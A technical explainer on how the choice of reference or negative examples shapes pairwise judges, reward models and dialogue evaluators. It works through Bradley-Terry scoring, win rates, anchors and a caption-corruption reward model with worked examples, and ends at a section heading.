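# Reference baselines for pairwise judges of AI output

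## What a pairwise judge measures, and where the reference enters

A pairwise judge is a model that takes a prompt and two outputs and returns either a verdict on which output is better or the probability that each one is. Developers of language models use these judges for outputs that a program can't check against an answer key, such as travel blog posts, because human raters are slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to rank finished models on benchmarks and to train new ones.

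A pairwise judge's verdict is always relative to a reference, which is the policy or answer against which people train, score or compare an output. (A policy is a model, or a model with fixed settings, treated as a source of outputs for given prompts.) The reference may be a human answer, a rival model, an earlier version of the same model or random text. The same output can get a very different score if the reference changes.

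### Two forms of judge

One form is the reward model, a learned judge that gives a single output a numerical score. Its builders usually start from a language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then train it on pairs in which a human labeler, or another model, has marked one output as chosen and the other as rejected. The finished reward model scores each output separately, and comparing two outputs means subtracting one score from the other.

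The other form is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the job. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They prompted the judge to compare two assistants' answers, explain the comparison briefly and finish with A, B or a tie. As the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

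The same study found serious weaknesses. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when it saw two very similar answers in both orders, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%. Padding an answer with a rephrased copy of its own list misled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of attempts and GPT-4 in 8.7%. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still puts position bias at up to 10–15 percentage points. It recommends running every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did. This remedy also affects the scores. If a judge always picks the first answer, every comparison becomes a tie, and because a tie counts as one half, every model scores 50%.

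A reward model gives each output its own score, so its preferences on any one prompt fit a single ordering. A prompted judge reads both outputs together, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which researchers call non-transitivity.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing zero

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that analysts have also used to rank sports teams. It turns two scores into a probability:

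P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs, r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73.1%, and a lead of 4 gives 98.2%. The lead is the logarithm of the odds that the first output wins, so any two of the probabilities among three outputs determine the third. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so the model requires A to beat C with probability 0.778. (The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and their product is 3.5.) Real preferences need not follow this rule. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human raters would follow it: every output has a fixed true value,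 each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two outputs follows a standard logistic distribution.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen output and y⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over the training pairs. A pair with equal scores costs about 0.69. A lead of 4 in the right direction costs 0.018, and a lead of 4 in the wrong direction costs 4.018. How hard a pair pushes on the scores depends on the probability that the model still gives to the wrong verdict, and at a correct lead of 4 that is 1.8%. Pairs with an obviously bad rejected output therefore soon stop teaching the model much. Whatever feature was enough to separate them is what it has learned.

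Now add to every score some quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The new lead is

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and f(x) has vanished. Every probability stays as it was, and so does the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma and call it a well-known problem of under-specification. In practice it means that a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a legal question do not show the cooking answer to be the better one, because adding 5 to every legal score would fit the data equally well. Nor does a score of 3 mean "good". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) draws the consequence for engineers: a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and anyone who wants to use it as a confidence level has to calibrate it first.

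More pairs of the usual kind do not help, since both outputs in such a pair answer the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would help somewhat, because they would leave only one constant free instead of one for each prompt, though somebody would still have to choose the zero. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons for a different reason, which is that they tend to pair outputs of more unequal value and so make labels more reliable.

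### Win rate

Benchmarks mostly avoid raw scores and report a win rate: the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a policy's output to its opponent's, a tie counting one half. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ, and a judge that reports probabilities,

W(π, ρ) = E[P(y beats y′ | x)], with y drawn from π and y′ from ρ

and the average runs over prompts as well as outputs. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out two properties of the measure. Swapping the two policies turns W into 100% − W, and a policy against itself scores 50%. So a win rate does have a natural midpoint, and the midpoint is the reference.

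Zhang and Ranganath prove that preference data alone do not support a measure defined without an opponent. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability of being preferred and to weight each prompt, output and opposing output by how often it occurs. Only the win rate and variants that apply an increasing function to each probability before averaging meet both requirements. One such variant averages the log odds. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for the preferences in question, this average equals the policy's mean score minus the reference's mean score, so changing the reference shifts every policy's result by the same amount.

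### Four places for a reference

A reference can enter as the rejected output in training, as the zero point of the score scale, as the opponent in evaluation, or as a floor that checks the judge. A single project may use several of these roles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the first three in its account of how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

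In training, the reference is the negative sampler, the process that supplies the rejected output in each pair. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, most of them from its own fine-tuned models, so a rejected output was typically a plausible response that a labeler liked less. Other designers have used much cruder negatives. Some dialogue evaluators from 2017, for example, used random replies. When chosen and rejected outputs come from two separate sources, the best-fitting score is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the output's probability under the chosen source divided by its probability under the rejected source.

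The zero point of the scale is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by the labelers scored 0 on average. This fixes the overall constant but not f(x) for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues define the score as a multiple of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is zero when the trained and reference policies give an output the same probability. For ordinary Bradley-Terry rankings, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making all scores sum to zero, because this minimises the total variance of the estimates.

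Using a reference as the opponent in evaluation saves money because it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing 22 models with one another takes 231 pairings, while comparing 21 of them with the remaining one takes 21. A reference that serves as the fixed opponent of every model tested is called an anchor. Ouyang and colleagues picked their 175-billion-parameter supervised model as the anchor because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". This choice fits the later measurements in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026).

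A floor is the score obtained by something that cannot be doing the task, such as a coin flip or a constant answer. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) reports 2A − 1, where A is the share of labelled pairs that a model puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. A model that orders 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly scores 0.44. Li also calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate A within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a judge that orders 52% of them correctly has not clearly beaten chance. The result holds only for the kind of pairs in the set, and a judge that scores above the floor on chat may still score at the floor on mathematics.

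### A worked example: the same two models, four references

In this example, an ideal judge has the true scores and reports exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. Model A's outputs always score 0 and model B's always score 0.5, and only the reference changes.

| Score of the reference | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 |
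| 0.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7 |

B leads by the same true margin in every row, but the visible gap grows from 0.7 to 12.4 points as the reference moves from far below the two models to halfway between them, then shrinks again as the reference moves far above them. This happens because the slope of the logistic curve at a win probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.014 near 98.6%. In Sun and colleagues' theory of training, p(1 − p) is also in the denominator of the error bound on a learned score difference, and they conclude that pairs should be fairly close in reward.

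When the reference narrows the gap between A and B, detecting that gap takes more prompts. If the judge returns one verdict per prompt instead of an exact probability, and the verdicts are independent, the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 2,200 prompts with the reference at −4, compared with about 120 with the reference at 0.25.

The stable order in the table depends on the assumption that each model performs equally well on every prompt. Suppose model C scores 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, while model A remains steady. Against a reference at −3, A wins 95.3% of comparisons and C wins 74.9%. Against a reference at 3, A wins 4.7% and C wins 25.1%, so the ranking reverses even though the judge makes no mistakes. C's bad outputs put it behind A against the weak reference, which A nearly always beats, and its good outputs put it ahead against the strong reference,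 which A rarely beats. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry model the same policy is best against every anchor, but that policy is the one that always produces the highest-scoring output. The theorem does not fix the order of the imperfect policies that benchmarks compare.

### Quality or difference

A high win rate from a real judge shows that the judge can tell the output from the reference and prefers the output. The reason could be better quality, or any feature that the judge favours and the reference lacks, such as length, fluency or staying on topic. When the reference is plainly worse than everything under test, both explanations predict high win rates. They predict different results for outputs that differ from the reference without being better, and for outputs that are better but resemble it.

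The AlpacaEval benchmark compares every model with stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own stored answers. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Some of the added detail may have improved the answers, but a 41-point difference within one model is hard to attribute to quality alone.

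Agreement with human raters is the usual evidence that a judge tracks quality rather than difference from its reference, but it is only partial evidence. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers inside it, and the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the models had not merely memorised particular raters' tastes. But the test pairs came from the same pool of outputs as the training pairs, so a shortcut that worked on the training pairs would also have worked on the test pairs.

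Tests that change the reference, or that bring in a standard from outside the judge, are more demanding. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. For each of 1,319 problems, the study stored 512 responses from each of three language models, used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N responses, and checked whether the pick was correct. The average score of the pick rose with N, and it could not have fallen, because the best of a larger pool never scores lower than the best of a smaller pool inside it. Accuracy rose at first but then fell, as larger pools led the reward model to replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

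## Dialogue evaluators trained against random replies

Around 2016, chatbot developers had no reliable automatic way to tell whether a reply was good. Metrics from machine translation, such as BLEU, count the word sequences that a reply shares with a human reply, but two good answers to the same message may have no words in common. The alternative was human ratings, which were impossible for some products. Google's Smart Reply, for example, suggested short answers to private emails that its engineers could not read.

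Several groups therefore trained evaluators on data that needed no ratings. They took real conversations, labelled the reply a person had sent as good, and labelled a substitute as bad. The substitute was either a chatbot's reply to the same message or a random reply from another conversation. The choice of substitute determined much of what the evaluator could detect.

### Telling human replies from machine replies

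Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained a network, called a discriminator, to tell human email replies from those of a fixed, production-scale Smart Reply model. They trained it on a separate set of emails, half with their human reply and half with a reply sampled from the Smart Reply model. Given an email and a reply, the discriminator estimated the probability that a person had written the reply. It was right 62.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The idea was to grade chatbots by the discriminator's accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better chatbot.

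It helps to see what the number measures. Write h(r | m) for the probability that a person answers message m with reply r, and g(r | m) for the probability that the chatbot does. If human and machine replies are equally common, the best possible discriminator reports

P(human | m, r) = h(r | m) / (h(r | m) + g(r | m))

and its log odds are log(h / g), the logarithm of the density ratio. Its accuracy is (1 + d) / 2, where d is the total variation distance between the two sources, a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). An accuracy of 62.5% therefore puts d at 0.25 or more, since a better discriminator might have found further differences. Quality does not appear in the formula. A chatbot that wrote better replies than people do would be just as easy to detect as one that wrote worse ones.

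The discriminator detected real but shallow differences. Its scores correlated strongly with length, and it scored longer replies higher even when they were incoherent. Models of this type were known to write replies that were too short, so length helped distinguish them from human replies. Kannan and Vinyals also sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and compared replies of equal length. The discriminator's ranking of these replies had almost no relation to the probability that the Smart Reply model gave each one (average rank correlation −0.02). It ranked "Ya" above "Yes" and left "Thank you" out of its top choices because the model overused the common phrases. Kannan and Vinyals pointed out that rarer wording is not better, and that they had no evidence that a chatbot which fooled the discriminator more often would do better with human raters.

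Bruni and Fernández had people label 900 dialogue passages from three datasets as real or artificial, and trained discriminators to do the same. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the discriminators were more accurate than the people on two of the three datasets, but agreement between the discriminators and the people was very low. A discriminator that detects artificial dialogue by cues people don't use can be accurate, but its judgment is a poor substitute for a human opinion.

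### Four checks and an error score

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot to fool a discriminator and then graded it with a separately trained evaluator. Their grade was adversarial success, the share of cases the evaluator labels incorrectly, which is 1 minus its accuracy. A high score could mean either a good chatbot or a useless evaluator, because a perfect chatbot would score 50%, and so would any chatbot if the evaluator guessed at random.

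To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues devised four tests whose right answers they knew in advance. In each test, they trained and tested the evaluator on two sets of dialogues, labelling one set human and the other machine regardless of who or what had produced them. The last two columns below show an invented example.

| Labelled "human" | Labelled "machine" | Ideal accuracy | Example accuracy | Deviation in points |
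|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Human dialogues | Random utterances | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Human dialogues | The same dialogues, with each reply replaced by the utterance that followed it | 100% | 70% | 30 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average deviation from the ideal, with equal weight on each test. In the example it is (5 + 0 + 10 + 30) / 4 = 11.25 points, or 0.1125. The fourth test is the hardest because the wrong reply comes from the same conversation, so its topic and style are right and only its position is wrong.

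A perfect evaluator has an error of 0, and a coin flip has an error of only 0.25, because its 50% accuracy is exactly right on the first two tests and 50 points off on the last two. Compared with that baseline, the paper's evaluators look weak. A simple classifier that used single words had an error of 0.232, and the neural evaluator that Li and colleagues chose for their results had 0.193. A combination of neural and word features had 0.152, but they preferred the purely neural design because it could learn end to end. If the chosen evaluator made no error on the first two tests, its accuracy on the last two averaged only about 61%.

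With this evaluator, the best version of the new chatbot had an adversarial success of 9.8%. The same kind of model without adversarial training had 4.9% when it always chose the most likely next word, but 37.2% when it sampled, meaning that it picked each word at random in proportion to its probability.

The sampled replies were often nonsense. One reply to a line about a doctor's test began "objects pick objects up objects". The four checks could not expose this, because the ones with an ideal of 100% contain no machine-generated replies. Li and colleagues therefore added a machine-versus-random test, in which the evaluator must tell the chatbot's replies from human replies drawn at random. High accuracy is good here, because it means the chatbot's replies differ from random ones. Accuracy was 95.2% for the adversarially trained chatbot, 94.5% for the most-likely-word method and 67.9% for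 sampling. The evaluator had apparently failed to distinguish sampled replies from human ones because they were as varied as human writing, even though they had little to do with the message.

This casts some doubt on the Smart Reply result too. Kannan and Vinyals's discriminator also judged sampled replies, and its accuracy of 62.5% corresponds to an adversarial success of 37.5%, almost the same figure. The datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But only a machine-versus-random test could have shown whether the Smart Reply samples were hard to detect because they were good.

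Human judges confirmed that the new chatbot was an improvement. On 200 items, they compared its replies with those of an earlier system, which chose among candidate replies by how well each one predicted the message. The new chatbot won 62%, lost 18% and tied 20%. In simulated three-turn conversations, it won 72%, lost 10% and tied 18%. The evaluator's adversarial success scores for the new chatbot and versions of the earlier system differed by less than three points, so they put the systems in the right order but gave little idea of the size of the gap.

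### RUBER and the random reply

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) used random replies as negative examples in training *RUBER*, an evaluator with two parts. One part compares a chatbot's reply with a person's reply, using word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of exact word matches. The other is a neural network that scores how well the chatbot's reply fits the message. They called this second part "unreferenced" because it scores replies without a human answer. It still has a reference in the wider sense, since it was trained to score replies by comparison with random ones.

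For each message q and true reply r in the training data, a program drew another reply r⁻ at random, and training minimised

J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

where s is the network's score and Δ is a fixed margin. The loss is positive until the true reply leads by Δ. After that it is zero, and the pair teaches the network nothing more. People wrote both replies, so fluency seldom separates them, whereas a difference of topic usually does.

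Tao and colleagues trained the network on about 1.45 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum, and asked nine volunteers to rate the replies of two chatbots as bad, borderline or good. The network's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.43 for a chatbot that retrieved existing replies and at 0.41 for one that wrote its own. Averaging the scores from the two parts of RUBER raised the correlations to 0.46 and 0.45, compared with 0.22 and zero for a standard version of BLEU. The volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.49 and 0.47 on average, so RUBER was close to the limit that such noisy ratings allow.

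That was a strong result for a method that used no ratings, and it was measured on actual chatbot replies rather than further random replies. It was probably also partly due to the chatbots of 2017. When many replies are off topic, an evaluator that checks whether replies are on topic will agree with people fairly often.

### DailyDialog++: irrelevant replies that stay on topic

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, tested whether evaluators can tell suitable replies from unsuitable ones when topic no longer separates them. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, has 19,071 short conversations with five suitable replies each. For 11,429 of them, annotators also wrote five unsuitable replies that use words or ideas from the conversation. In one conversation, a man says that doing 30 push-ups a minute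 is a piece of cake. The unsuitable replies include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and an offer of cake before the gym. Other annotators then removed or rewrote any unsuitable reply that might pass as an answer.

The test had equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable replies, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The evaluators were two sizes of RUBER's network and two models built on BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google. BERT+DNN adds a small network on top of BERT's fixed output. DEB was the study's own evaluator, and its training included 727 million Reddit exchanges, again with random replies as negatives. The table gives accuracy in percent.

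| Evaluator | Trained on random negatives: random test | Trained on random negatives: human-written test | Trained on both: random test | Trained on both: human-written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 | 60.1 | 73.9 | 86.6 |
| RUBER | 78.2 | 65.0 | 75.1 | 83.9 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 | 68.9 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| DEB | 88.3 | 66.8 | 88.7 | 92.7 |

Every evaluator trained only on random negatives scored at least 13 points lower when the unsuitable replies stayed on topic. The ranking also changed, with DEB leading RUBER-Large by six points on random replies but trailing it by two on the human-written, on-topic ones. Hundreds of millions of extra training pairs had made DEB much better at telling suitable replies from random ones, but hardly any better at telling them from unsuitable replies on the same topic. It accepted more than half of the human-written unsuitable replies.

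A crude test by Sai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reversed the word order of suitable replies, which keeps every word but produces gibberish. RUBER accepted 77.5% of the original replies and 71.3% of the reversed ones. DEB's acceptance rate fell further, from 87.9% to 60.0%.

Adding human-written negatives for just 100 conversations, 1% of the supply, raised the share of such replies that DEB caught from 45.6% to 70.9%. But when RUBER-Large was trained on human-written negatives alone, it scored 90.5% on the human-written test and only 64.0% on random replies, which any reader would find easier. It had evidently learned to recognize annotators' trick replies rather than to judge whether a reply is suitable. It may have relied partly on length, because the trick replies average 13.8 words and the suitable ones 10.1.

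Annotators rated five real chatbots' replies to 100 conversations, which gives a check on whether accuracy on either test carries over to real chatbots. DEB's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, RUBER-Large's 0.26 and RUBER's 0.13. BERT+DNN's correlation was only 0.01, although it had classified three quarters of the random test correctly. RUBER's figure is also far below the one from 2017. The two studies differ in language, chatbots and the part of RUBER tested, but such a drop would be expected once chatbots mostly stay on topic.

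### Making harder negatives by machine

Because paying people to write thousands of bad replies is expensive, *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) uses language models to generate them. The first method, mask-and-fill, blanks out parts of a relevant sentence and has a model fill the gaps using a different conversation as context. A guest's reply about enjoying a hotel stay can turn into one about enjoying "the marriage". The second method gives the model keywords from the right conversation but has it continue a wrong one. When the question is how long it took to get a licence, the generated reply might be "We will bring our license and documents."

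Researchers trained BERT-based evaluators on DailyDialog++, using five random replies per conversation as negative examples and five more negatives from one other source. They then compared the evaluators' scores with 1,500 human ratings of replies, nearly all written by chatbots.

| Source of the other five negatives | Accuracy, human-written test | Accuracy, random test | Rank correlation with ratings |
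|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.31 |
| Rule-based edits, such as swapped names and added negations | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.36 |
| Keywords, including related words | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.40 |
| Human-written replies | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.37 |

Both methods closed most of the gap to human-written negatives on the human-written test. The ranking by agreement with raters, in the last column, was different. Rule-based edits brought no gain on the human-written test but produced the second-best agreement with raters. Human-written negatives scored highest on the human-written test but came third in agreement with raters. Gupta and colleagues suggest that chatbots make the kinds of mistake that the edits imitate, such as contradictions and wrong facts, more often than annotators think to write them. On this evidence, a negative's resemblance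 to the errors of the systems under evaluation matters more than its difficulty.

Even the best of these correlations, 0.40, leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained. All the evaluators also tended to reject valid replies that answer indirectly. For example, if someone replies to "Will you join us for the concert?" by saying that it is supposed to rain this week, a person understands a probable no. The next year, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) found in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* that degenerate replies could score as well as human ones, or better, on the trained metrics of the time.

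### What language-model evaluators changed

Developers now mostly prompt a general-purpose language model to do this work. Such a model was not trained for the task on random replies, and it does not share the older evaluators' tendency to accept unsuitable replies that are on topic. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several models on DailyDialog++. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the human-written unsuitable replies but accepted only 80.4% of the suitable ones, and the Gemini and Claude models behaved much the same. DEB, which was trained on random replies, had accepted 88% of the suitable replies but also most of the unsuitable ones. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the dataset's own human-written unsuitable replies was more balanced, accepting 91.8% of suitable replies and rejecting 90.3% of unsuitable ones. These language models are old, so the size of the gap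 may well have changed.

Specialised training also gave an advantage in a related task. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, and that researchers in the two fields repeat each other's mistakes because they rarely read each other's papers. In one experiment, models judged whether a news summary was supported by its article. The best prompted model's verdicts correlated with human judgments at 0.50, while a metric trained on human labels for this task reached 0.59. Two of the prompted models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, whereas human raters agreed with one another on 73%. Judges that agree this closely probably rely on the same features of the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

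Judging a whole conversation is harder than judging one reply. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that work through dialogue, includes a language-model judge and human ratings of 360 dialogues. Agreement was 0.70 for how natural the dialogue sounded and 0.51 for whether it was logically coherent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language-model judges also still share the discriminator's bias towards longer answers, which *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) lists among their known faults, along with biases towards a position and towards their own writing.

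In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges with carefully designed negatives. They had a language model write pairs of conversations about a source document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation, such as a contradiction of an earlier answer or an invented fact. They did not create the flawed conversation by damaging a copy of the good one, because a judge could then find the one difference without assessing anything. The good conversation also gave the assistant an opportunity to make the same kind of error. If the flaw was an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asked something that the document could not answer, and the assistant said so. A judge got credit only if it named the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

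The 21 judges varied widely in skill. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1959 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 762. Gemini's odds of a fully correct answer on the same pair of conversations were therefore nearly 1,000 times those of gpt-oss-20b. Of the seven types of flaw, the weaker judges overused "evasion" as an explanation, the weakest by 41.6 percentage points.

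Despite these precautions, the scores depended partly on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original pairs, and it ranked second as a judge. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

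## A reward model trained on damaged captions

Dialogue evaluators improved when their bad examples stayed close to the good ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a reward model on this principle in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. The model scores responses about images. In each training pair, the chosen output is a caption written by a person, and the rejected output is usually a damaged copy of that caption. Almost everything else stays fixed, so the system is a good case for studying how the choice of rejected output affects scores. Li, Fan and colleagues also derive a formula for this effect.

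### One linear layer on a frozen model

The system starts from Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that take both images and text. Li and colleagues froze the model, so training changes none of its parameters. Given an image, a prompt and a response, the model produces a list of numbers at each token of the response (2,048 numbers in the version with 2 billion parameters, or 2B). A program averages these lists over the response, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and adds up the results:

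s(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the image with its prompt, y is the response, h is the average list and w is the list of weights, called a linear head. In the 2B version, training adjusts only these 2,048 weights.

The numbers come from four layers below the top of the network in the 2B model and twelve layers below it in the 8B and 32B models. On the 4B model, reading from the best layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points of benchmark accuracy. Li and colleagues chose the layer using Multimodal RewardBench, a set of response pairs with preference labels, and used no human preferences anywhere else.

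The chosen captions come from PixMo, a public collection of detailed image descriptions. A short program supplies the rejected ones. The table shows the mix in one set of 15,000 pairs.

| Damage to the caption | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, number, size or spatial word replaced | 50% | 1.00 |
| All such words replaced | 15% | 1.00 |
| Ending replaced with another caption's ending | 17% | 0.82 |
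| Sentences reordered and about 30% of them dropped | 10% | 0.69 |
| Whole caption replaced with another image's | 8% | 1.10 |

A caption about two brown horses beside a red fence might be changed to make the fence blue. The program builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

Training takes eight pairs at a time and compares every chosen caption with every rejected one, which makes 64 comparisons. Each caption stays paired with its own image, so most comparisons are between the true caption of one image and the damaged caption of another. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with every score difference multiplied by 0.1.

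### What the best score is

Suppose for the moment that the score could be any function at all. Take two items a and b, each an image with a prompt and a caption. Let P(a) be the frequency of a among the chosen items and Q(a) its frequency among the rejected ones. If training draws the two sides of a comparison independently, a appears as the chosen item against b with frequency P(a)Q(b), and the reverse happens with frequency P(b)Q(a). When the score of a exceeds the score of b by δ, these two cases together add

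P(a)Q(b) · log(1 + e^(−δ)) + P(b)Q(a) · log(1 + e^δ)

to the loss. The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^δ = P(a)Q(b) / (P(b)Q(a)), or δ = log(P(a)/Q(a)) − log(P(b)/Q(b))

A single score produces this difference for every pair at once:

s*(x, y) = log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) + C

where p(y | x) is the probability of the caption under the good source and q(y | x) is its probability under the negative sampler, averaged over the originals that the sampler might have damaged. The frequency of the image itself cancels, because both sources use the same images. This is Proposition 1 of the study, apart from the factor of 0.1, which makes the best score ten times as large.

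C is one constant for the whole dataset because the comparisons between images put the prompts on a common scale. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the free quantity f(x) can vary with the prompt.

Noise-contrastive estimation uses the same ratio. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) defines the method as approximating a data distribution by training a classifier to tell data from noise. A statistician who chose the noise knows its density and can multiply the ratio by it to estimate the data's density alone. Nobody does this with a reward model, so its score still depends on the negative sampler.

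The real training differs from the derivation in several ways. One is that eight of the 64 comparisons in a batch pair a caption with its own damaged copy, so the two sides are not independent. Li and colleagues work out the effect for a prompt with two possible responses, where the good source gives the first one 80% of the time and the damage always swaps one for the other. Independent comparisons alone would make the first response's reward higher by log 16, or 2.77. Including the eight dependent comparisons reduces the difference to log 11, or 2.40.

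The derivation also requires that each source can produce anything the other can. The sampler violates this when it returns the caption of another image, because the good source gives that caption zero probability for this image. The logarithm is then minus infinity, and training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores further apart. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), on networks that learn to generate data by fooling a classifier, makes the same assumption about its two sources. Without it, some points never appear in training, and the classifier's output there is undefined.

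A head with 2,048 weights also can't represent every function. The formula describes the function that most of the comparisons push the head towards, and only testing can show what a trained head has learned.

### A toy case

Whether this score reflects accuracy depends on the sampler. In a small example, 90% of the good answers to a prompt are accurate. One sampler draws random answers from the whole dataset. One in a hundred of these fits the prompt, and 90% of those that fit are accurate. A second sampler takes a good answer and changes one fact, which makes accurate answers inaccurate and, in this idealised case, inaccurate answers accurate.

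| Answer | Share of good answers | Share of random negatives | Score | Share of one-fact negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 0.9% | ln 100 = 4.6 | 10% | ln 9 = 2.2 |
| Inaccurate | 10% | 0.1% | ln 100 = 4.6 | 90% | −ln 9 = −2.2 |

With random negatives, both answers are a hundred times as common in the good source as in the sampler, so they get the same score. The reward model's scores separate answers to this prompt from answers to other prompts, but they don't reflect accuracy. With one-fact negatives, the accurate answer scores 4.4 higher than the other, a win probability of 98.8%. The difference would be 2.2 if training compared each answer only with its own altered copy, and about 3.7 in batches of eight.

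The result depends on the good answers being mostly accurate. If only 40% of them were accurate, a reward model trained the same way would score inaccurate answers higher, because the label records which answer came first, regardless of accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested whether their heads had learned about accuracy or only about editing. They planted a single error in copies of captions written by a model. The heads ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time, but so did the untrained model when texts were ranked by the probability it assigned them. Edits that kept the caption true were more informative. The untrained model still ranked the original higher 91% of the time, so it was responding to the wording. The 2B head ranked the original higher 51.2% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from a judge of accuracy when both versions are true. The 8B head did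 so only 29.1% of the time, so it favored the edited copies for some reason other than accuracy.

### Negatives that differ in too many ways

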